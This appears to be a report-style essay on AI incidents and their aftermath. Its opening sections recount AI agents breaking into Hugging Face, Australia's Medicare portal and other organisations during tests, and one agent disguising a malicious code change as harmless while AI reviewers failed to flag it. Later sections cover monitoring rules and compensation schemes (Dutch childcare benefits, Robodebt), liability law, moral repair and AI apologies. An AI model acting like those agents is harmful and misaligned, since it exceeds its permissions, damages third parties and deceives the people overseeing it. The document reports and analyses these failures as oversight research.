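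The search of old records has found many more cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide by the time of the hearing. In Australia, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

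On 10 November Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review. It plans a law in 2027 that would make companies report such incidents and would create a regulator able to impose large penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

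HeadTopics reports that the Medicare break-in broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for it. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Hugging Face reported its break-in, although its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In July it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability. In its email, OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, which would help the agency secure its portal but not pay for the staff time spent on the incident.

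### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had also broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. In one case, a model created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest break-in therefore took about three months or more to become public, a delay similar to the one in the Medicare case.

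Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it chose what to pause and for how long. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar break-ins at Australian government websites. The search was a sensible response to another company's failure, but outsiders cannot judge the result without knowing how many real break-ins the search would miss.

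### What depended on the victim or on chance

The two OpenAI cases differ most in who noticed the break-in:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim discovered it | By 13 July | After OpenAI's email of 10 September |
| OpenAI discovered its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the Prime Minister |

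Hugging Face detected the attack, ended it and announced it. Services Australia did none of these, and Kwon agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI found the Medicare case only in a search prompted by the Hugging Face attack. If those agents had attacked a company that noticed nothing, OpenAI might have begun its search much later.

The July alert inside OpenAI was also partly luck, because it concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that relies on such luck will tend to find break-ins that are conspicuous or affect well-defended victims. Small public bodies and charities may be the least likely to notice an intruder, so they have the most to gain when developers search their own logs.

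### Reviewing agents that outpace their overseers

People cannot follow every action of this many agents. The agents on the main message board sent about ten messages or files a minute, day and night, for five days. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that, according to OpenAI, the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours.

Reading the records afterwards is no easier. Many of the 1,300 transcripts contained millions of words or parts of words. If each were a million words long, one person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than 40 years to read them all. OpenAI's own search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day.

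Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI readers missed data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the reasoning of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The researchers found no case of an AI reader lying, but they were not confident they would have detected one.

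Staff at OpenAI had time to act on the warnings they missed, but they lacked a rule that unexplained behaviour should stop the test. People there first saw the unauthorised activity more than six weeks before the attack, and the alerts in June and July also reached staff in time.

OpenAI has since introduced something close to such a rule. An AI monitor reads agents' reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. In July, the agents did much of their work over 13 hours. Had everyone kept to these limits, the delay between detection and a pause would have been at most an hour.

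OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied that attack, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar ones. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not respond, so that a missed message would no longer leave the agents running.

False alarms will interrupt legitimate tests, but restarting a test usually causes little trouble. The same rule would be harder to apply to agents in everyday use. An agent moving a hospital's appointments to a new system could do harm if it stopped halfway, so its operator would need a safe stopping point and staff ready to finish the job.

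## What do people harmed by an AI system receive?

Stopping an agent or correcting a model does nothing for the people it has already harmed, and press reports suggest that few of them receive money. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public database maintained by volunteers. They found compensation in 65 (6%).

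The researchers read through the incidents and noted how people had responded. In 671 cases, someone had done more than issue a statement. The researchers used 200 of these cases to define ten kinds of action, grouped under four goals. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to search the rest of the database for each kind of action.

| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions counted |
|---|---|---|
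| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal of content or recall (11%), design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), discontinuation (4%) |

Only compensation gives anything to the people harmed, and some of these labels sound more generous than the actions they cover. "Acknowledgment" includes denials, such as Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. Most of what counts as "remedy" is punishment, and fines normally go to the state.

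The paper is also inconsistent about removing harmful content, which its table lists as reform but its text discusses as remedy. The 28% for reform must include content removal, because the other three reform actions add up to only 238 incidents, or 22%, even if none overlap. Counting content removal as remedy instead would raise the remedy figure from 15% to as much as 26%, but the share of incidents with compensation would stay at 6%.

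The 6% figure is approximate. Three people checked a sample of 200 incidents and found that the model had labelled the actions correctly 87% of the time and the people or organisations behind them 79% of the time. Because compensation is rare, even a low error rate could change the figure a lot. If the model had wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases would be mistakes.

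Relying on press reports could bias the figure in either direction. Journalists rarely learn of private settlements, and some lawsuits were still undecided when the study ended, so the true share may be higher. But journalists also favour prominent cases, in which companies are under more pressure to pay, so it may instead be lower.

The amounts in the study range from €3,800, which a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over its autocomplete suggestions, to $10.5 million for people whose background checks were inaccurate. Affected users took legal action in 84 incidents, but they had little say in whether anyone paid, how much, or to whom.

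### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has spent billions of euros trying to compensate people after a scandal in which an algorithm played a part. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped many parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some families lost their homes. Social workers took more than 1,600 children away from affected parents.

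The algorithm blamed in NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) is only part of the explanation. The tax office began using its risk-scoring model in 2013, years after the first harsh demands. The model helped decide which applications staff would check, and it was more likely to give high scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. The tax office later admitted that staff had also given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

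Officials, not the model, set the size of the demands. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a full benefit over a small error, and for years the courts agreed. In 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had played a role, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). A model that treated every nationality equally would have spread the demands more fairly, but they would have been just as ruinous.

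### How the Dutch scheme calculates a payment

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation, and about 69,600 did. Palmen (2026), in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the official progress report by the junior minister in charge, describes what happens next:

1. **First check.** Officials briefly review the case. Parents who pass are entitled to €30,000.
2. **Full assessment.** A caseworker goes through each year's records and hears the parent's account. If the state was at fault, the caseworker explains what happened and apologises on its behalf. An independent committee advises on planned refusals.
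3. **Additional damage.** Parents whose losses exceed the standard payment, perhaps because they lost a house or a job, can claim more.

In the full assessment, the state compensates parents for the money it wrongly took or withheld, then adds 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. If the total is below €30,000, the state raises it to €30,000.

Suppose the state wrongly reclaimed €20,000 from a mother whose problems lasted eight years. Ignoring interest and other extras, she would receive €20,000 plus €5,000 plus €8,000, a total of €33,000. If the state had reclaimed €8,000, the formula would give €18,000, so she would receive the €30,000 minimum instead.

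A flat formula means parents don't have to document every loss, but it compensates them poorly for unusual losses. The half-yearly payment runs until the date of the assessment, so each further year of waiting adds only €1,000 to the award, and nothing if the calculated award is still below the minimum.

By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. About 60% received the minimum payment, and the average was roughly €40,400. The state can also cancel or pay parents' debts, and by early 2024 it had done so for €887 million of debts and arrears. Their children receive between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on age, and the government expected about 95,000 to qualify, according to NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021).

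### Errors in both directions

The scheme has to sort people into categories, as did the fraud checks that made it necessary, and it has wrongly accepted some parents and wrongly rejected others. The scheme's first check rejected about 14,800 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. Any of these parents would have received nothing if they had given up after the first refusal.

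The scheme also appears to have paid many people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million. The ministry replied that nobody could reliably determine the number without reassessing every file, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

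If NRC's sources are right, there could be fewer than 24,000 real victims, plus any the scheme missed. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* gives a similar figure of 26,000 falsely accused families.

The ministry explained that officials had widely assumed the tax office's records of letters were incomplete. The government therefore chose to believe parents who said they had never received a letter. This was defensible at first, because an office that had falsely accused thousands of people could not reasonably demand that they prove their innocence with documents it might have lost. It became harder to defend as evidence accumulated. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored several internal warnings, and that the resulting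 caseload delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money. Doing so would have meant sending families repayment demands again, some perhaps by mistake.

### Delays and cost

The scheme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament. Just over €1.7 billion of that went on the payments to parents described above. The total also covers debts, children, local support and administration. It comes to about €158,000 per recognised parent, almost four times the average award. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion altogether.

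Much of the delay came from parents challenging decisions. They had lodged 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, and 8,703 were still open. Officials had upheld, at least in part, 37% of the objections they had ruled on. The law allows up to 18 weeks for a decision when a committee advises on the objection, but in late 2025 the committee's part alone took an average of 21 weeks. Court deadlines achieve little when a body has too few people to do the work. Courts had ordered the scheme to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases.

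Claims for additional damage took even longer. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to assess their actual losses. The government announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) estimated that clearing this queue would have taken another 15 years. According to a ministerial letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), a commission led by Van Dam advised the government in January 2025 to cut the number of routes for these claims to two and use one set of generous flat rates for both.

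The government took the advice. Parents can now claim through MijnHerstel, an online service, or through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where they tell their story to a person. Those with complicated losses can later ask for an individual calculation, which can produce a lower figure than the flat rates because it involves a closer examination of causes.

By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed for additional damage and 3,300 had received it. That September, Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, told parliament that SGH was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675 for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. Four out of five claimants choose SGH, even though an offer takes about three months there and can take less than one online, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris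 grijpt opnieuw in*. IamExpat gives longer waits of 180 days at SGH and 45 days online. Many parents seem willing to wait longer for a person to hear them.

Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is now expected to miss the 2027 target and that members of parliament are irritated by the lack of concrete steps. More than 4,000 people are also waiting for practical help from their municipality. In Amsterdam, children and young people wait an average of 15 months. Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October to set clearer steps and time limits for this help.

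Court rulings may add to the cost. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state must compensate three children for their own losses, although they had already received €6,000 or €8,000 each and their mother had received €197,092. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, published by the partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, reports that the court regarded the children's flat payment as a helping hand, not as compensation for actual damage. It also reports that the court called the family's case exceptional, so other children would have to prove that the state was careless towards them and that this caused their losses.

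### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people with a much simpler automated system that used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records into 26 equal fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and was out of work for the second, the software averaged those earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so an honest claim for unemployment benefit looked like an overpayment. The claimant then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The fraud score also mishandled irregular wages, but here anyone who saw the calculation could have spotted the error.

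When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The government agreed to cancel or refund the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, a few hundred dollars per person. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a royal commission uncovered more about what officials knew.

Refunds began in 2020, within a year of the government abandoning the method. Officials could find most of the averaged debts in their own records so, unlike the Dutch, they did not have to judge each person's story. Compensation for the other harm the debts caused took five years longer.

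### Appeals

An appeal can restore what someone has lost without a lawsuit or a special scheme, but most people don't appeal. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to America's public health insurance for older and disabled people, often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million such requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

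These figures cover all denials, whether or not a plan used AI, so they do not measure how often an AI system is wrong. They also do not show that about 80% of all denials were mistakes. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document.

Appeals still seem to leave many errors uncorrected. About 306,000 appeals succeeded, but 2.8 million denials were never appealed. If just a fifth of those denials were wrong, there would be about 565,000 uncorrected errors, well above the number that appeals corrected.

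At the same rates, 57 of the 490 honest households flagged by the benefits office would appeal and 47 would win. The other 443 would stay under suspicion. An office that treats each appeal as a separate dispute would pay the 47 and close their files. It could help many more households by finding out why the 47 won. If many of them had irregular wages, it could search its records for other households with the same pattern and restore their payments without waiting for them to complain.

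At present, the household bears the whole cost of a delayed appeal. If the office kept paying the rent until it decided the appeal, a year's delay would cost the office money, and managers would have a reason to decide appeals faster.

### What a claimant must prove in court

People who can't appeal, or whose losses go beyond the decision itself, may have to sue. The EU's AI Act lets them complain to a regulator but does not give them a claim for compensation. That depends on other laws, which differ in what they ask a claimant to prove:

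| Law | What the claimant must show | What the defendant can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product caused injury or another covered loss | The product was not defective, or did not cause the loss |
| California's AB 316, with ordinary liability law | The AI caused the harm, which was foreseeable from the defendant's conduct | It did not cause or could not foresee the harm, or others share the fault |
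| Vietnam's AI law | A high-risk system caused the harm | One of the law's exemptions applies |
| English negligence law | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, causing a foreseeable loss | It took reasonable care, or owed no duty |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into their own law, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If several companies are liable, a claimant may be able to recover the full amount from any of them. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), a company that puts its own name on someone else's AI product, or substantially modifies it without authorisation, can become liable as its manufacturer.

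Proving a defect in an AI system is difficult without access to its inner workings. The directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect in certain cases, such as when the defendant withholds relevant evidence, the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. This means a breach of the AI Act's requirements can help injured people win their claims.

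The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient harmed because a faulty risk estimate delayed their sepsis treatment could claim under it. It generally does not cover purely financial losses, such as a household's loss of rent support, and it does not cover discrimination on its own.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims and would have let people seek evidence before deciding whether to sue, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Under the law that remains, a court can order a company to disclose evidence only after proceedings have started. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, warn that people may be reluctant to sue, or may settle without knowing how strong their case is. They favour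 shifting the burden of proof to the defendant in AI cases, as European discrimination law already does once a claimant establishes an initial case.

California's AB 316 makes a narrower change. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An article on Mondaq traces the idea to cases such as Air Canada's, in which the airline told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument, and most courts probably would have done the same without a special law. AB 316 spares claimants that dispute, but they still have the harder task of showing what the company did wrong and that this caused their loss.

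Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, goes furthest. If a high-risk system harms someone, the business using it must generally compensate that person even if it complied fully with the law. Legal 500's *Who Pays When An AI System Causes Harm Despite Compliance?* (2026) adds that the business can then recover the money from its supplier if their contract allows it. The injured person doesn't have to work out which company was at fault, but a small business with a weak contract could end up paying for a large supplier's mistake.

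An automated lending system counts as high-risk only if, among other conditions, the bank acts on its decisions without an independent credit officer's approval. A bank could therefore avoid the strict rule for high-risk systems by adding an officer who approves everything, a loophole similar to the GDPR's.

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that existing law can handle AI. It expects contracts to settle most disputes and negligence law to cover much of the rest. A summary on Mondaq gives the example of a radiologist, who owes patients the same duty of care whether or not she uses AI. The company that built her diagnostic tool may also owe them a duty of care if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of the general-purpose model that the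 tool is built on is less likely to be liable, because it may not have been able to foresee that use.

The taskforce considers that a developer that has sent out updates to address risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This could discourage repair, because a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to update an old product. Courts could remove that incentive by also holding developers responsible when they know of a dangerous fault and fail to fix it.

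### Should liability depend on fault?

Under a fault-based rule, a company pays for harm its AI system causes only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Supporters of the fault-based rule argue that it rewards care, because testing and monitoring protect customers and also help the company defend itself in court. It also seems fairer not to penalise a company that took every reasonable precaution.

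Under a fault-based rule, a claimant needs evidence of carelessness, but the company usually holds it. Some harm will also occur even with reasonable care. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess 10,000 loan applications a year, and despite every sensible precaution the system costs ten applicants €20,000 each. A slower process would have avoided these losses, but the AI saves the bank €15 per application. Under the fault-based rule, the bank gains €150,000 and the ten applicants lose €200,000. Under strict liability, the bank would have to pay the €200,000, so it would do better to keep the slower process.

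The example also shows why strict liability can be a better incentive than a duty to take care. A court can judge whether the bank tested its system properly, but will rarely consider whether the bank should have used AI at all. A bank that has to pay for all the damage must consider that itself. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost over thousands of customers, which an applicant who has lost €20,000 can't do.

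But applying strict liability only to AI could keep a worse human process in use. Imagine an AI tool misses 5 tumours in every 1,000 scans and doctors working without it miss 10. If a hospital had to pay for every tumour the AI missed, but only for those that doctors missed through carelessness, it might save money by rejecting the tool, and more patients would suffer. Applying the same rule to people and machines doing the same work would solve this, but it would mean changing much more than AI law. English law already comes close in some cases. The taskforce notes that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it had bought, even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

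The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where the person harmed did not choose the system and can't inspect it, and the organisation using it could have chosen another process. The benefits office meets all these conditions. However, a payment made without a finding of fault would not establish that the office had wronged anyone, which may matter to a household it suspected of fraud.

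Neither rule helps people with small losses much. A household that missed €700 in rent support would spend more than that on a lawyer. EU law allows some organisations to sue on behalf of a group, but Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that such cases are expensive and hard to fund. The office already has a list of every payment it stopped, so it could recheck the files and pay what it owes without waiting for a lawsuit.

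## What is left to mend after a decision is reversed and compensation is paid?

In August 2020, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had helped to set, and most students' results improved. A year later, students in Bangladesh still felt that the boards had treated them unjustly, and teachers were still angry at having been blamed. Reversing a decision can restore what people lost without settling who was responsible for the wrong, whether they admit it, or why anyone should trust them next time.

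### The A-level grades in Bangladesh

A levels are the main exams for university entrance in England, and students in more than 160 countries take them. In Bangladesh, entry costs about $574 a subject, and the results decide scholarships and university places at home and abroad. When the pandemic forced exam boards to cancel the 2020 exams, they based grades on teachers' estimates, a ranking of the students in each subject, and a statistical adjustment that took account of the school's past results. Ofqual, which regulates the boards, produced the algorithm for England, and the boards graded students abroad in a similar way.

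*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what happened in Bangladesh from interviews with 33 students and 14 teachers. Many people feared retribution if they talked, so the researchers began with informal conversations in September 2020 and held 103 of them. Formal interviews started in July 2021 and lasted about an hour each, and 44 of the 47 participants gave two.

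The grading method suited Bangladesh poorly. Students there often leave serious revision to the last month or two, so their earlier work was a poor guide to how they would have done. Many schools had no thorough records of that work, so teachers had to improvise mock exams. Teachers mark mock exams harshly to make students work harder, and many assumed the algorithm would raise the grades to allow for this, but it did not. The boards explained the adjustment only at the end of July, weeks after teachers had submitted their grades.

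The results came out on 11 August and students protested. They could not reach the boards, so many blamed their teachers, one of whom had 83 missed calls in two hours. On 17 August Cambridge, one of the two boards, announced that nobody would receive less than their teacher's grade. All 33 students in the study kept their grades or got better ones. Many students apologised to their teachers, and some brought flowers. The teacher with the missed calls was moved by this but remained angry with the boards, "who used us as human shields". Students were glad of the better grades, but one described a "bad aftertaste", and most still felt they had had no say.

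### The algorithmic imprint

Ehsan and colleagues use the term "algorithmic imprint" for what remains after an organisation stops using an algorithm. The imprint can affect data and procedures, relationships between people, and how individuals feel and how they understand what happened to them.

The ranking is their clearest example. The algorithm could not handle ties, so the boards told teachers to put every student in order, even when two were equally good. Suppose two equally strong students were on the border between an A and a B. A teacher who had to rank one above the other might give the first an A and the second a B to match the ranking. When the boards dropped the statistical adjustment, they kept the teachers' grades, so the second student would still have had a B.

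*Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) tells students that the algorithm ultimately had no impact on anyone's final grade. That may be true of the calculation, but every teacher Ehsan and colleagues asked said they would have graded differently without the forced ranking.

The study has limits. The teachers were answering a hypothetical question about a year after the event, so their answers do not establish how many grades the ranking changed. Much of the evidence about lasting injustice comes from the second round of interviews, in which the researchers introduced the idea of the imprint and encouraged people to think with it. Any replacement for the exams would also have caused some of the distress. The teachers' anger at the boards is harder to discount, because it was about something specific the boards had done to them.

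### Six tasks of moral repair

The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argued in *Moral Repair* (2006) that no wrong is ever undone. What happens afterwards either does right by the victim or does not. She set out six tasks, which Wong and Rieder (2025), in *After Harm*, apply to algorithms:

| Walker's task | What it involves after an algorithm has done harm |
|---|---|
| Place responsibility on those who did the wrong or share in it | Hold to account the people who developed, deployed or authorised the system |
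| Acknowledge and address the wrong and the harm | Withdraw the system, reverse decisions and pay compensation, but also admit fault, apologise and promise that it will not recur |
| Reinstate moral standards | Reaffirm the norms that the system broke, or establish ones that were missing |
| Restore trust in those standards | Give people confidence that designers and users of algorithms will respect them |
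| Nourish hope | Give people reason to believe that those who uphold the standards deserve trust |
| Reconnect wrongdoers and the people they wronged | Work towards mutual respect, which may be difficult after a serious injury |

Wong and Rieder use the A-level case to argue that reversing the grades was not enough. Checking each task in turn suggests that in Britain officials did more than reverse them, but that little of it helped people in Bangladesh.

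Responsibility may still need to be settled. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned within about a week of the reversal. But the prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm", which could not be held responsible, even though people had commissioned, designed and approved it. Two members of a task force on AI and equality complained in Prospect, a British magazine, that they had seen few processes as confusing as the way Ofqual and the government built and deployed the algorithm. In Bangladesh, responsibility first fell on the teachers, who had no say in the method.

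*Acknowledgement.* The boards reversed the grades in six days. In England, the education secretary and Ofqual's chair publicly apologised. But one student in Bangladesh recalled that the boards never explicitly acknowledged removing the algorithm. Teachers received neither pay nor recognition for months of extra work.

Britain's statistics regulator reviewed the episode and, according to *Automating Visualization Quality Assessment* (2021), recommended that anyone using algorithms to assess students should be open, check quality throughout and meet a public need. These norms are sensible, but the regulator set them mainly for British public bodies.

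Students and teachers in Bangladesh largely regained their trust in each other, but there is little sign in the interviews that either group came to trust the boards again.

People also need a reason to hope that the harm will not recur, and an assurance is more convincing when they can see it kept. England's government cancelled exams again in 2021 and let teachers decide the grades without an algorithm. This gave students, at least those in England, a better reason for hope than a promise would have.

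Wong and Rieder want those responsible to reconnect with students and teachers by meeting them directly. Ehsan and colleagues describe no such meeting, and the teachers they interviewed spoke of "faceless" organisations in Britain.

The framework identifies needs that payment does not meet. A board could have paid every teacher for the extra hours without telling the students that the teachers were not to blame. However, an organisation cannot tell from the list when it has done enough, and some people want no more contact with those who wronged them. A household with rent arrears may reasonably prefer its money this week to a meeting next month. An organisation might also offer a ceremony because it costs less than compensation. Walker's tasks do not justify that, since they include addressing the harm.

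Wong and Rieder also stress her warning that victims suffer a "second injury" if the community or authority they turn to ignores them or treats their complaint as trivial. The benefits office inflicts this injury on households whenever it leaves an appeal unopened for a year, even if it eventually pays them in full.

### When nobody accepts the blame

A responsibility gap makes Walker's first task difficult. Wong and Rieder tentatively propose "communal responsibility" when individual responsibility is unclear or insufficient. The community should then acknowledge the victims, offer them relief, reaffirm the standards that the harm called into question and make sure the injustice is addressed.

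The A-level case is a weak test of this proposal because the organisations responsible were easy to name, but it gives some idea of what a community can achieve without them. Students and teachers repaired their own relationship with apologies and flowers, but they could not regrade anyone or make the boards explain themselves. It is also unclear which community should have acted. The students' neighbours in Dhaka could offer sympathy, while the public with influence over the boards was in Britain and heard mostly about students there.

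Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain that wrongly stopped shoppers because its facial recognition system flagged them, is a more promising example. Its stores have since closed, so a shopper who still wants an apology has almost nobody to ask. A city council could hold a hearing, put her account on the public record and state that shops must not treat people this way, but it could not make the company take responsibility or rebuild her relationship with it. Communal repair can therefore acknowledge a wrong, uphold standards and sustain hope, but it cannot accomplish the parts of Walker's list that require the wrongdoer.

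One objection is that this shifts the cost away from those who profited. If the software firm keeps its fee while taxpayers compensate the households, the public, including those households, pays for the firm's mistake. Companies would also have a reason to keep responsibility unclear, because taxpayers would pay whenever the chain of suppliers was too complicated to establish who was at fault.

The best reply is that a community can make sure victims receive help without paying for it itself. Wong and Rieder also count ensuring accountability among the community's duties, so they are not letting wrongdoers go free. In Britain, motor insurers must fund a body that compensates victims of hit-and-run drivers, so the money comes from the motoring sector even when nobody can find the driver. A levy on companies that sell or use high-risk AI could pay for a similar fund, which could recover its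 costs if an investigation later identified who was at fault.

This answers the objection about money if the levy exists before the harm occurs. It does not fully answer the objection about blame, because a household may still want to hear from whoever decided to stop its rent support.

### Restoring an earlier state or undoing inequality

Reversing a decision returns people to their earlier position, which may itself have been unfair. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, argue that the usual mathematical corrections for unfair algorithms, such as ignoring characteristics like race or equalising error rates between groups, cannot deal with this. Both corrections can leave a wider inequality in place.

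They propose "algorithmic reparation" instead, which draws on theories of intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages linked to characteristics such as race, gender and class combine and cannot be understood separately. It aims to "name, unmask, and undo" harms in how systems distribute resources and portray people. Developers would build and adjust systems with this aim, and leave out or eradicate them where necessary.

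Reparation can conflict with restoration. Suppose teachers' grades would have sent 40% of a rich school's students to university and 10% of a poor school's. An algorithm that relied on past results then cut the poor school's share to 5%. Restoration would return it to 10%, but someone who wanted reparation would ask why it was only 10% before the algorithm was used. If the 30-point gap between the schools came from decades of worse funding, returning to 10% would restore an injustice.

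Reparation has its own difficulties. Nobody knows exactly what the poor school's share would have been in a fair society. If the number of university places is fixed, raising that share takes places from other students, who did not cause the inequality. Students at the poor school who received the right grades would also benefit, while a wrongly downgraded student at the rich school would gain nothing. To favour a disadvantaged group, a system must also use characteristics that it should ignore under another idea of fairness.

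Walker's account fits neither side neatly. She denies that repair can mean a return to the status quo and wants to bring relationships to a "morally adequate form", which could require reform. But she is concerned with the relationship damaged by a particular wrong, and does not require every wrongdoer to correct a whole society's history.

One workable approach would be to make up for individual losses first, because the organisation that caused them can calculate and repay them without deciding what a fair society looks like. The public would then decide what to do about the wider inequality. An exam board has neither the authority nor the means to decide how a country funds its schools, but it can stop using past results in a way that penalises good students at poor schools.

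### What an apology does to trust

Many AI systems now apologise for their mistakes, and researchers have tested how this affects people's trust. The results are mixed, and most come from brief, artificial situations.

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 512 people in China read a conversation where an AI doctor gave faulty advice about fish oil. Participants trusted the AI doctor more when it then blamed itself for retrieving inaccurate information than when it blamed the user for providing too little. The AI doctor also offered either facts or sympathy. Facts worked better when it took the blame, and sympathy worked better when it blamed the user. Nobody's health was at stake, so real patients may react more strongly.

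Other studies suggest the opposite. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot made mistakes while guiding people. The robot regained the most trust when it blamed outside factors and the least when it admitted a lack of integrity. The type of failure may explain part of the difference, since people may forgive a mistake more easily than dishonesty.

People also seem to like explanations. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people invented conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. Participants chose between pairs of apologies. One kind only said sorry, another explained the cause and a third expressed sympathy.

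| Mistake | Preferred apology |
|---|---|
| Wrong time for a booking | Explanation |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman because of her gender | Sympathy |
| Citing an article that did not exist | No clear preference |

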